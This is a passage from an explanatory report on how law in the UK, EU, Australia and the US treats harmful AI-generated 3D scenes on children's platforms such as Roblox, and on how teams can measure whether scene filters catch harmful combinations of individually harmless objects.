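Now suppose that a user arranges blocky, childlike avatars in a sexual scene and saves it. The result depends heavily on the country.

| Law | Could a blocky figure count as a child? | What else would prosecutors have to prove? |
|---|---|---|
| US, section 1466A | Yes, if it depicts a minor | Usually that the depiction is obscene |
| UK, prohibited images | Yes, if the predominant impression is of a child | That the image is pornographic and obscene, and shows a listed subject |
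| EU, 2011 directive | Probably not, because the image must be realistic | That it shows sexually explicit conduct or has a primarily sexual purpose |
| Australia, Criminal Code | Yes, if it appears to be under 18 | That reasonable people would find it offensive |

Prosecutors may struggle to prove the figure's age, because the same blocky body can represent a 40-year-old or a nine-year-old. A classroom or a sign giving the character's age could settle the matter. In Britain the test is the impression the image conveys, so a sign in the picture is stronger evidence than a chat message elsewhere. For another offence in the 2026 Act, which was not in force by late August, any sound or information associated with an image will also count. But that offence applies only if a reasonable person would think the people shown are real.

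The purpose of the scene matters too. If two 12-year-olds make it as a crude joke, a British court might decide that they didn't make it mainly for sexual arousal. The Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the prosecution service, must consent before a case can begin. A platform should still block the scene, since its rules can be much stricter than the criminal law.

### A pose that lasts ten seconds

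In the third case, two players move their avatars into a sexual pose, hold it for ten seconds and walk away. Each avatar and movement is harmless by itself, so any offence depends on the combination.

While the pose lasts, nearby players' devices draw pictures of it, and British law covers images produced by any means. But Section 62 is a possession offence, and it isn't obvious that anyone possesses a picture that a device displays for a sixtieth of a second and then discards. The American offence of producing a depiction fits better, though prosecutors would have to prove that each player knowingly took part. If one avatar was standing still and the other moved into position, perhaps only the player who moved knowingly took part.

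If RM3 captures the scene, or a bystander reports it with a screenshot, Roblox then holds what may be the first lasting copy of something that was only briefly on players' screens. Its legal duties to report such material could apply from that point. If one player is an adult and the other a child, prosecutors may not need the image, because grooming laws can cover the adult's behaviour.

### Why blocking the result may be too late

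Blocking a swastika or a bloody wound after it has been generated is soon enough, because the harm comes from somebody seeing it. But making an illegal depiction of a child can itself be an offence, so prompt filters and changes to the model matter more here because they can prevent it from being generated.

Letting only the maker see an illegal object doesn't solve the problem either, because the object is still illegal and the platform may still be storing it.

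A company that operates worldwide could apply the broadest definition everywhere. This is simpler than using a different filter in each country, but it would probably block more harmless scenes, such as a game about bathing a baby.

### The legal limits on testing

To measure a filter's recall, testers need examples of what it is supposed to catch. They can generate as many examples of weapons and gore as they like, but testing with illegal material can itself be a crime. If a tester asks a 3D generator for such material and the filter fails, the tester has produced it.

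Testers can avoid generating illegal material by disconnecting the generator and checking only whether the prompt filter refuses the request. They can't test an output filter this way, because there would be no output to check.

In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether AI could produce illegal material, or faced significant legal risk if they did, so developers couldn't identify when their safeguards failed. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI, reported that most companies had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods".

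The American law has no general exception for safety testing. Section 1466A includes a defence for someone who possessed fewer than three depictions and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This could protect a tester who came across a depiction by accident, but not a tester who built a test set. The defence doesn't apply to producing the material. Because the law covers attempts, even a request that the filter refuses could carry some legal risk.

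Britain is creating a specific defence for people who test technology. Sections 111 and 112 of the Crime and Policing Act, in force since 29 June 2026, let the government authorise testing that would otherwise involve offences such as making indecent images, possessing prohibited images or possessing an illegal generator. The authorisation can carry conditions and fees. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove abuse images from the internet, as possible testers.

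The Act's new defence covers a tester only after ministers have made regulations and then authorised that tester. The regulations need Parliament's approval under the procedure set out in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. AISI expected the government to approve only a small number of organisations, so an academic who wants to test a children's world-building tool may not be covered.

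The defence may also not cover the testing of many filters. It covers testing whether technology was made, or could be used, to create illegal material. Testing Build with its filters switched on qualifies, because Build creates things. RM3 only examines scenes that players have already made, so testing it on a collection of illegal scenes may not qualify.

Without authorisation, testers have to use legal substitutes. They could test whether a filter recognises childlike avatars in harmless scenes and, separately, whether it recognises sexual poses between adult avatars. But a filter might pass both tests and still miss the illegal combination, just as image filters missed harmful combinations of things that are harmless on their own.

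## What child-safety law requires of platforms

A platform doesn't commit a crime just because its filter misses an illegal combination, since the main offences require knowledge. But child-safety regulation requires platforms to look for risks to children and reduce them in advance. It also covers much that adults may legally see, such as bullying and graphic violence.

Legislators wrote most of these rules with posts, videos and messages in mind. How well the rules fit a tool that generates worlds depends on whether they cover the output of the platform's own model, whether they require the platform to judge whole scenes, and what they require it to do for children in particular.

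| Regime | Does the platform's own AI output count? | Must it judge the whole scene? | Main duties to children |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, once other users can encounter it | Not expressly, but it must use relevant information it has | Assess risks before major changes and keep the most harmful content from children |
| European Union | Yes, for the general duty to minors | Not expressly | Ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security |
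| Australia | Yes, under the government's expectations | Not expressly, though "material" can combine several forms | Limit contact by adults, make accounts private and check ages |
| United States (federal) | Unsettled | No | Get a parent's consent before collecting data from under-13s |

### United Kingdom: content that other users can encounter

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates services where people can encounter content that other users have generated, uploaded or shared. According to Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), AI-generated content that users share counts in the same way as content made by people, even if the platform's own tool produced it. The letter mentions text, audio, images and videos, and a note adds "other forms of data", so meshes and scripts should count too.

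The Act also counts content that a user generates with an automated tool as user-generated content. If a child asks Build for a forest and the model adds a gory corpse, the published game is still user-generated content.

These duties apply only to content that other users can encounter. They probably don't cover a Cube object that only its maker can see, or a Build game before the child shares the link. Similarly, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot is unregulated if people interact only with it and not with other users, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography.

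The ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) acknowledged in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI. They proposed a power to extend it, by regulations, to AI services it doesn't cover. Parliament passed two relevant Acts in April. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood expected the government to use its new powers to regulate AI more strictly.

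Even if ministers introduce the proposed duties, those duties would concern illegal content and the use of AI to commit serious offences. They wouldn't cover a terrifying but legal monster seen only by the nine-year-old who made it.

The Act doesn't specify whether a platform should judge items individually or whole scenes. But when a platform decides whether content is illegal or harmful to children, Section 192 requires it to consider all relevant information reasonably available. If it has a record of both an insulting sign and the house the sign points to, it should arguably judge them together. A platform that keeps no record of how the items in a scene relate to each other could argue that the information wasn't available.

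Platforms must prevent children of all ages from encountering pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also protect children in at-risk age groups from other harms, including bullying, hate and realistic serious violence. This includes violence against fictional creatures, so slaughtering a dragon may count, but killing a blocky zombie probably doesn't because the violence must be realistic.

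Before making a significant change to its service, a platform must assess the risks the change poses to children. The assessment must cover how the service works as well as the content on it, so a platform that lets children build together should consider what they could make by combining approved objects. This is the closest the Act comes to addressing compositional harm in advance, but it only requires the platform to assess the feature, not to check every scene.

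### What Ofcom asked Roblox to do

On 12 March 2026, Ofcom wrote to the companies behind Roblox, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It demanded stronger protection from grooming, safer feeds, an end to testing products on children, and effective enforcement of minimum ages, though not every demand applied to every service. Under the demand on product testing, companies had to assess the risks of major updates, such as new AI tools, before releasing them, and tell Ofcom when they had done so.

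The companies had seven weeks to answer. Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) lists three new commitments from Roblox:

- It would use highly effective age checks to ensure that it suggests only games suitable for a user's age.
- It would let parents switch off direct chat entirely for under-16s.
- It would notify Ofcom when it had assessed the risks of a significant change.

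The notification goes beyond what the Act requires. It gives Ofcom a chance to request and examine the assessment before a new tool reaches children. Build had not launched in the UK by the end of October, so its launch there could be an early test of this promise.

In its reply to Ofcom, Roblox wrote that it already considers AI risks before significant launches. It reviews projects for safety, legal matters, information security and external relations through a process called Trust by Design. Roblox redacted the explanation of how the process works, so outsiders can't tell whether the company tests combinations of objects or only single ones.

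Roblox also disputed part of Ofcom's request, arguing that neither the Act nor Ofcom's children's code specifically requires it to use highly effective age checks, and that the law lets services choose alternative measures in proportion to their risks. This argument has some basis in the Act, whose strictest age-check duty has an exception for services that ban the relevant content, such as pornography, for all users.

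Ofcom stressed that its report did not assess whether the companies comply with the Act. The new commitments deal more with contact and with access to games than with filtering generated content, and the report gives no error rates for that filtering.

In Ofcom's survey from November and December 2025, 25% of children aged 8 to 17 recalled harmful content on Roblox, the same share as on WhatsApp. The percentage appears to be of children who had come across harmful content somewhere online. It doesn't separate scenes that people built from things they wrote in chat.

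A different case may show how Ofcom treats harm from a platform's own model. *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, by the law firm Katten, describes Ofcom's investigations of X, over its Grok chatbot, and of Novi, which runs an AI service called Joi.com, for alleged breaches of the Act. Ofcom (2026) was still giving updates on the Grok investigation in October.

On 16 November, Ofcom sent the government draft changes to its codes on illegal content and the protection of children, according to DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reported that the changes would require platforms to do more against child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material. Companies that break the rules could be fined up to 10% of their global revenue. The changes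 can't take effect until ministers put them before Parliament.

Ofcom has already pushed some file-sharing services to adopt hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The technique works well against copies, but it can't detect an illegal object that a model has just generated, so a 3D platform would need another check for new material.

### European Union: a duty that covers the whole service

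Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use, except those run by the smallest companies, to take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. The duty covers the service and not just what users upload, so it still applies when the platform's own model makes a frightening object. It seems to cover even an object that only one child sees, which would make it broader than the British rule.

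The Act is less clear about who is liable for generated content. Article 6 protects a platform that stores information provided by a user, as long as the platform doesn't know the information is illegal and acts quickly once it does. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a platform can lose this protection if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge or control of the content. A company whose model designed a whole scene has plainly done more than store it, but may not have known what the scene contained.

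In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how platforms can meet Article 28 of the Digital Services Act. They aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies. Under the guidelines, platforms should review the risks to minors at least once a year and whenever they make significant changes. Children's accounts should be private by default, and strangers shouldn't be able to contact the children.

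The guidelines also recommend technical measures, such as detecting harmful prompts, to prevent users from generating or spreading content that is harmful to minors through a platform's AI systems. A platform that only filtered prompts would still miss harmful scenes that result from innocent requests.

Neither Article 28 nor the guidelines specify whether a platform should judge a scene as a whole or judge its parts separately. Article 8 bars governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything users store or share. Roblox can choose to run RM3, and a regulator could object if the company's protections were too weak, but EU law probably doesn't allow an order to inspect every scene.

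Roblox must also follow the stricter rules for very large platforms by January 2027. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors and risks from the design or use of the service. Platforms must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks before launching it. A generator for complete scenes could well qualify. Companies that breach the Act can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

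National regulators can also act. In January 2026, the Dutch authority ACM opened an investigation into whether Roblox does enough to protect minors. Opening an investigation shows only that the regulator has concerns.

The EU's AI Act adds little to these requirements. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The ban might apply to a generated character that manipulates children into hurting themselves, but it is unlikely to apply to an obscene sculpture.

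Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them as AI-made. The requirement was originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed a grace period for tools already on the market. Article 50 doesn't list 3D objects, although it would cover a generated texture or soundtrack. The marks could help researchers count AI-made material, but they don't make the material safer.

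### Australia: expectations about AI and findings about contact

Australia has the most direct rule on a platform's own AI model. Under its Basic Online Safety Expectations, which the government amended in 2024, services with generative AI should build in safety measures and minimise the use of their AI to produce unlawful or harmful material. These expectations apply even if only the user sees the result.

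Enforcement is weak because companies don't face fines merely for failing to meet an expectation. But the regulator, eSafety, can legally require them to report on what they are doing, and it sent reporting notices to Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam in April 2026. Companies that ignored the notices risked fines of up to A$825,000 a day, according to Particle News' *Australia orders Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam to detail child safety measures*.

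The notices covered content that users build as well as contact by adults. Dawn's *Australia’s online watchdog targets Roblox and Minecraft over extreme content* reported that the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, cited games that recreated mass shootings and concentration camps. Roblox replied that it strictly prohibits extreme content. A filter that checks objects one at a time would be bad at catching re-enactments like these.

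Australia's industry codes and standards, by contrast, are binding under the Online Safety Act 2021, which defines "material" to include text, data, sounds, images and any combination of forms. That definition can cover a complete scene, but it doesn't require platforms to check one. According to The Queenslander's *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards* (2026), games platforms have also had to find out players' ages since March 2026 and keep children away from dangerous content, such as sexual or self-harm references.

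The standard for messaging and gaming services requires private accounts for children by default and a reporting system that tells users the outcome of their complaints. In February 2026, the regulator began testing nine of the improvements Roblox had promised in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Under Australian Scrutiny Amid Child-Grooming Concern* (2026).

In August, eSafety published what its tests had found:

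- Adults could send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent.
- Adults and children could reply to each other's posts on forums outside games.
- Anyone on Roblox could see a child's connections.
- Anyone could also see a child's profile, including the avatar and interests, and the child had no way to restrict this.

All four findings concern contact or privacy. The regulator didn't report any tests of whether generated objects or assembled scenes were safe.

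Roblox maintained that it was meeting its obligations but gave a court-enforceable undertaking to prevent adults from contacting children they don't know without parental consent, make children's accounts private by default, and improve its reporting system. It also agreed to hire an independent auditor to assess its safety measures, including age estimation. This was the first outside audit required under the Australian Act.

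Roblox had three months, until November, to make the changes. The undertaking isn't a court ruling that Roblox broke the law, but if Roblox breaches it, the regulator can ask the Federal Court to order compliance. The audit could produce useful evidence about filters if the auditor tests them, but the regulator doesn't mention generative tools or combinations in its description.

The regulator reported on all four gaming companies in October. Some of them, including Roblox, had added protections since April, but the regulator still found significant gaps. *Fortnite* and *Minecraft* relied on players to state their own ages before letting adults use features the regulator considers high-risk. In *Minecraft*, these features include unmoderated servers run by other people, where Microsoft's filters may not check what players build.

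### United States: mostly data rules

No US federal law requires platforms in general to assess and reduce risks to children the way British and European law does. The main federal law on children online, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), regulates personal data. A service aimed at children under 13, or one that knows it has them as users, must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting most personal information from them.

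The Federal Trade Commission amended its COPPA rule in 2025, and companies generally had until 22 April 2026 to comply. Faceprints and voiceprints now count as personal information. Companies need a written security programme and can't keep children's data indefinitely. They also need separate consent to share the data with others unless the sharing is integral to the service. The Commission says training AI isn't integral.

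COPPA affects filters indirectly. A platform might need parents' permission to send screenshots and conversations from children's games to another company to train that company's scene classifier, which could make realistic examples harder to collect. But COPPA doesn't require the platform to have a filter, so a company could follow every privacy rule and still let its model generate anything.

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images shared without the subject's consent. Its definition of a platform includes services for user-generated games. The law also covers AI-made fakes, but only if they would look authentic to a reasonable person. A photorealistic figure of a classmate could qualify, but a blocky avatar labeled with her name almost certainly wouldn't.

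The Kids Online Safety Act would impose a much broader duty. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. Senators reintroduced it in 2025, and it doesn't appear to have become law. The Senate bill would require platforms, including online video games, to design their features with reasonable care to prevent listed harms to minors. A generator is a feature, so a platform might have to consider what children could build with it, even if no single object broke a rule.

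Three California laws fill some of the gaps, but none requires a platform to assess whether a scene is safe. One, in force since January 2026, prevents companies from defending themselves in court by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Another sets safety rules for companion chatbots but exempts video game characters that discuss only the game and can't talk about self-harm or sexual conduct. The third, due to take effect in January 2027, will require operating systems to pass users' age ranges to apps.

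### Whether Section 230 covers what a model makes

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, is the main reason Americans can rarely sue a platform over what its users post. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The protection doesn't cover information that the service is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing.

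Supporters of legal protection for generative tools argue that the model is a neutral tool, like a word processor that corrects spelling, because the user starts the process and chooses what to ask for. Courts have protected services that automatically transform what users provide. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that Yelp didn't become the author of a bad review by turning users' scores into a star rating. Supporters also argue that a platform that could be sued over every harmful object its filter missed might withdraw the tool instead of improving the filter.

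Opponents answer that a rating only summarises what users wrote, while a generator supplies most of the content itself. A child who types "cosy forest game" doesn't choose the shapes, textures, rules or signs. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it shouldn't protect generative AI. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested, though not in a ruling, that AI can go beyond selecting or organising other people's content, and that such output might not be protected.

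Courts may use a more precise test, such as whether a website materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The federal appeals court that covers California, where Roblox is based, applied that test in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com lost protection for requiring users to answer questions about details such as their sex and sexual orientation, which it used to match people with housing, but kept it for an open comments box where users chose what to write.

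Suppose that a game contains a sign falsely accusing a real teacher of a crime. Under the *Roommates* test, the result could depend on how the sign came about:

- If a child asked for a game about school and the model invented the accusation, the platform's model created the unlawful part. Its claim to protection would be weak.
- If the child typed the accusation and the model only displayed it on a sign, the child provided the unlawful part. The platform would have a much stronger claim.
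- If the model made plain letter blocks and players arranged them into the accusation, the platform made every object but not the message. It would probably be protected.

The last result gives platforms less reason to take compositional harm seriously, because their defence is stronger the more the harm depends on how players combine harmless parts. But a platform will find it harder to blame its users if its tool arranges the whole scene, as Build does.

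No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a generative model's output. In the best-known early case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over a chatbot after her teenage son's death. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, but the case didn't settle the Section 230 question because the company had relied on the First Amendment instead.

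People can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the appeals court that had decided *Roommates* let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The parents claimed that the feature, which was Snap's own design and not a user's message, had encouraged a fatal car crash. A family might similarly argue that a children's world-builder without an output filter is a defective product, even if users wrote all the prompts.

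A platform that loses Section 230's protection is liable only if the person suing proves a legal wrong, and many of the things a children's filter should block are lawful. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that even violent video games sold to minors are protected speech. A parent whose child had nightmares after meeting a generated monster would therefore struggle to win, even if the law considered the platform the monster's author.

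### Lawsuits, settlements and the Senate inquiry

Most American cases against Roblox concern adults contacting children. By April 2026 the company faced more than 140 US lawsuits alleging that it had enabled child sexual exploitation, according to Particle News. In December 2025 a panel of federal judges sent the federal cases to one judge in northern California for the stages before trial. The transfer avoids repeating work in many courts, but doesn't mean the claims are true.

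The typical allegation is that an adult met a child on Roblox, gained the child's trust and moved the conversation to another app. Better checks of 3D scenes would do little to prevent this. But judges in these cases may decide whether Section 230 protects Roblox from liability for the design of its safety systems, which could affect later claims about generative tools.

Some states have also complained about what people build. Louisiana sued Roblox in August 2025, alleging that it failed to protect children from predators and listing sexually suggestive games, including one named after Jeffrey Epstein's island. Kentucky sued that October, alleging that children could play games recreating the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk. If the allegations are accurate, Roblox failed to judge these games as a whole. The allegations don't show whether the creators used AI.

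Roblox has settled with other states, including Nevada. In April 2026 it agreed to pay Alabama and West Virginia a total of more than $23 million. These disputes were mainly about protecting children from adults. A settlement can change how a platform works without a trial, but it means no court rules on whether the company broke the law or whether Section 230 would have protected it.

The Senate inquiry also focuses on exploitation. Lang (2026) reported in *The U.S. Senate Is Investigating Roblox Over Child Safety* that Senators Hawley and Durbin cited cases in which adults allegedly used Roblox to groom and extort children or arrange to meet them. Roblox had until 31 August to answer the senators' questions about its users, revenue and safety systems.

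The senators pointed out that Roblox reported 65,381 suspected cases of child sexual exploitation in 2025, more than double the figure for 2024. The reports went to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives them from online companies. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or both, and the total doesn't separate out reports that involved a 3D object or scene.

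Lang also describes a class action alleging that Roblox profits from minors who design, develop and test games without the protections that employees have. The lead plaintiff claims to have worked more than 40 hours a week, unpaid, between the ages of 11 and 13, on teams led by adults. A child can be at risk in this way even while building a harmless world, and no filter on the world itself would detect it.

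## How to test a filter for whole scenes

British and EU laws sometimes require a platform to assess the risks of a new building tool, but a platform can do this without measuring how many harmful scenes its filter misses. A competent team could measure that number with methods researchers developed for pictures, conversations and social media posts.

### Defining a scene

People can't label a scene consistently unless they judge the same thing. The team should therefore record five details for every test item:

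- everything in the scene, including avatars, text and scripts
- the viewpoints from which players or cameras see it
- the length of play, such as 30 seconds
- the written rule that the scene might break
- the age group that would see it

The viewpoints should include fixed cameras and players' views along several routes, because a dozen random cameras will often miss a slur that can be read from only a few directions.

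The length of play matters because some rules depend on repetition. Roblox allows "occasional mild violence" in games labelled Minimal and "repeated mild violence" in those labelled Mild, so a snapshot of one pirate hitting another isn't enough to tell which label fits.

The rule also has to be specific. Zhang, Mak and colleagues wrote a ban on anything "disturbing" for the Capybara app, but two careful people could disagree about whether a haunted house breaks it.

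Some scenes need a different verdict for each age group. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), a study of romantic role-play with chatbots, parents and experts widely agreed that sexually explicit exchanges were wrong for all minors. They accepted crushes and flirting at 12 or 13, but kissing only for older teenagers. Several thought maturity, which a filter can't measure, mattered more than age. If a platform adopted similar limits, a test scene in which two avatars kiss at a school dance could be a violation for nine-year-olds but harmless for 17-year-olds.

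The people who label a scene need to examine it closely, perhaps days later. Roblox's reporting tool copies the main objects needed to draw a scene, and a test team could save scenes in a similar way. A still copy doesn't preserve movement, so the team should also record the players' actions and replay them.

The labellers should see everything in the scene, while the filter should receive only what it would get in normal use. If the filter misses an offensive sign because its snapshots left the sign out, that still counts as a miss. The team should record which parts of the scene the snapshots captured, because this kind of miss has to be fixed with better cameras rather than more training.

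### Matched versions of each combination

In the earlier example, a sign that reads "Smelliest monster in town, this way" points to a house with a girl's name over the door. The team builds this scene, then makes three variants by replacing only the sign, only the house, and both. The last column shows the verdicts of a poor filter that reacts only to the word "smelliest".

| Sign | End of the path | Correct verdict | Poor filter's verdict |
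|---|---|---|---|
| "Smelliest monster" | House with the girl's name | Harmful | Harmful |
| "Best cakes" | House with the girl's name | Harmless | Harmless |
| "Smelliest monster" | Cartoon monster's cave | Harmless | Harmful |
| "Best cakes" | Cartoon monster's cave | Harmless | Harmless |

The poor filter catches every insult of this kind, so its recall is 100%. Its mistake shows up only on the matched twins, the three harmless versions, where its false-positive rate is one in three. The design resembles the four-way comparison that Lee, Shu and Xiong used for models that answer questions about pictures.

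A fifth version should keep the insulting sign and the girl's house but turn the arrow towards the cave, to expose a filter that only checks whether both parts are present.

The replacements can introduce accidental clues. If the team always builds the harmful scene first and edits it to make the harmless ones, the new signs may float slightly above the ground. A filter trained on such scenes could learn that floating signs are safe. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in 10,115 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair accompany the same question, but only one makes the question unsafe to answer. The researchers edited some pictures from safe to unsafe and others from unsafe to safe, so signs of editing don't reveal which picture is unsafe.

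Wu and colleagues also discarded questions that were clearly risky even without a picture. Three AI models then judged each pair, and the researchers kept a pair only if the majority found one version safe and the other unsafe. A team testing a scene filter could screen candidates the same way, but people should label the final test, because AI judges may miss the same combinations that an AI filter misses.

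The team must keep some combinations out of the filter's training data. If the filter trains on the sign and the house together, a test with a new insult or a differently coloured house is too easy. All versions of a combination should therefore go into the same set, either training or test. Image filters in the TwoHamsters study did much worse on pairs they had not trained on. The team can also add to the test any combinations that moderators discover after the filter's training ends, since these are the closest available match to future memes.

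The more unrelated combinations a test includes, the smaller its margin of error. If a filter catches 160 out of 200 unrelated combinations, its recall is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. With 50 combinations and the same recall, the margin is about 11 points. Testing ten versions of each insult would show more about how the filter handles that insult, but the ten versions wouldn't count as independent tests.

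### Harmless scenes that look harmful

Matched twins are artificial, so the test also needs realistic hard negatives, which are harmless scenes that look risky. *OVERT* (2025) tests whether image generators refuse too much, using 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 unsafe ones, all generated automatically. A team testing a scene filter could generate test cases the same way and add real false alarms, such as games that a platform restored after an appeal.

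Pirate games are an obvious choice for testing whether a filter blocks acceptable scenes. Roblox's Minimal label allows light unrealistic blood, so a brief cartoon sword fight shouldn't trigger a filter even for five-year-olds. Its Moderate label allows gambling content that players can't use, so a Wild West saloon may have a decorative roulette wheel. A filter shouldn't flag the wheel just because a childlike avatar is standing beside it.

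History lessons are harder to test because the policy may not make clear whether a scene is allowed. A museum game might display a Nazi flag beside an explanation, while another game flies the same flag above a players' clubhouse. The platform has to decide whether the museum is acceptable before anyone can count a detection there as a false alarm.

The team should report the filter's false-positive rate on hard negatives (harmless scenes that resemble harmful ones) separately from its rate on ordinary harmless scenes. A filter that wrongly flags 10% of history lessons may flag almost no farms or racetracks, so a combined rate would depend mainly on how many of each kind of scene the team tested.

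### Stand-ins for illegal material

Testers usually can't create illegal scenes, but they can test some of the same abilities with legal ones. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tests whether removing pictures of children from a generator's training data stops it from making abuse images. The researchers used the combination "child wearing glasses" as a legal substitute.

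A team could test a scene filter by temporarily adding a harmless rule, such as that childlike avatars may not wear glasses. The filter should flag a childlike avatar in glasses, but approve an adult avatar in glasses or a childlike avatar without them. This tests whether the filter can connect a figure's apparent age with another of its features, which separate tests of age and pose would miss. Passing this test doesn't prove that the filter would recognise abuse.

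Even recognising a child can be difficult. The study tested detectors on nearly 10,000 captioned pictures, including drawings and pictures that showed only part of a body. The best image-only detector found 87.9% of the pictures with children and wrongly flagged 10.9% of the rest. If a filter also had to recognise a pose separately, and did so 90% of the time, it would get both right in about 79% of cases (0.879 × 0.9), assuming independent mistakes. Children may be even harder to recognise when they are shown as blocky avatars.

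*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a way to assess whether someone has specialised an image model for abuse material without asking the model for pictures. The researchers say they never possessed, accessed or generated any such material. The method could help a platform decide which models to allow, but it doesn't test a filter that examines finished scenes.

### Who decides what is harmful

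Parents agree more about which broad categories to block than about particular cases. In *YouthCare* (2025), a study of a video-filtering tool for families, all the parents wanted to block violence and pornography, but their specific concerns varied.

People can disagree about whether content is suitable for children even when it has an age label. In *eaSEL* (2025), people judged AI-written questions for parents and children to discuss after watching a video. Some objected to dangerous themes that came from the videos, although every video was tagged as suitable for ages five to eight. A team testing a scene filter therefore shouldn't assume that a game is harmless because it has a child-friendly label.

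These studies are about videos, and parents may judge a world differently when their own child can walk around in it. The team could ask parents of children in the relevant age group, from several countries, to judge scenes alongside trained moderators. The team shouldn't show children harmful scenes, but it could ask them which of the permitted scenes they find frightening.

A third label helps when people reasonably disagree. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues at Apple add "borderline" to "safe" and "unsafe" in a test of pictures combined with text. They argue that failing to separate borderline cases leads models to block too much or to allow clearly harmful material. A team testing a scene filter could calculate recall from the clearly harmful scenes and separately report how many borderline scenes the filter flags.

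Two people can agree on how to label most scenes and still disagree about which ones are harmful. Suppose they label 1,000 scenes. Both call the same ten harmful and the same 970 harmless, and each calls a different ten of the remaining 20 harmful. They agree on 98% of all scenes, but on only ten of the 30 that at least one of them called harmful.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement and still works when one label is much more common than the other. It equals (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. For two labels, C is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share labelled harmful. Here q is 2%, so C is 3.9% and AC1 is 0.98. Because harmful scenes are so rare, raters can reach this score while disagreeing about many of them, so the team should also report agreement on the harmful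 scenes alone.

The team also needs a human score for comparison. Roblox (2025) says it deploys AI only when the AI's precision and recall are significantly higher than those of humans working at scale. To check this for scenes, the team could have ordinary moderators judge the test scenes at their normal speed, then compare their decisions and the filter's with those of a careful panel.

### Measuring the filter and generator together

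Two basic measures apply to scenes that the team has already built:

- **Recall on combinations** = harmful combinations flagged / all harmful combinations tested
- **False-positive rate on matched twins** = harmless twins flagged / all harmless twins tested

The team should also report the share of sets in which the filter judges every version correctly. A filter that flips a coin for each scene would get all four versions of the sign and house right only one time in 16.

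When a generator makes the scenes, the team has to separate a successful filter from a failed request. It can first run the generator with the filters off, in a closed test, and find which harmful scenes it can build as requested. It then turns the filters on and repeats those requests with the same random settings:

**Defence rate** = 1 − (harmful scenes that get through / harmful scenes the generator can build)

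This measure is close to the conditional defence rate that Zhang, Liang and colleagues used for pictures. Because the generator runs without filters first, the count also includes scenes that a prompt filter would prevent.

Here are invented results for two tools that each received 1,000 harmful requests:

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful scenes it can build | 300 | 950 |
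| Stopped by filters | 60 | 570 |
| Got through | 240 | 380 |
| Requests without a harmful result | 76% | 62% |
| Defence rate | 20% | 60% |

The weak generator looks safer if the team counts all 1,000 requests, because it failed to build 700 of the scenes. Its filters stopped only one in five of the 300 scenes it did build. If the company improved the generator until it could build 950 scenes, without changing the filters, 760 harmful scenes would get through. Failed requests are also the main reason Stable Diffusion 1.4 looked safer than FLUX.1.

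The team must also check that the generator can build the harmless twins, because a low false-positive rate on twins it never built would not show that the filter allows harmless scenes. In the TwoHamsters study, the image model Janus-Pro drew both requested things in 74.00% of its pictures for harmful requests but only 17.80% for harmless ones, possibly because the harmless pairs were rare in its training data.

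A filter can also be right by luck. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) describes an earlier test, MSTS, which labels answers "safe by accident" if they are safe only because the model failed to recognise the risk. If a scene filter gives reasons, the team can check whether it reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. A filter that flags the sign and house because it mistakes the chimney for a weapon is right about this scene but will probably miss the next insult.

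### When harmful scenes are rare

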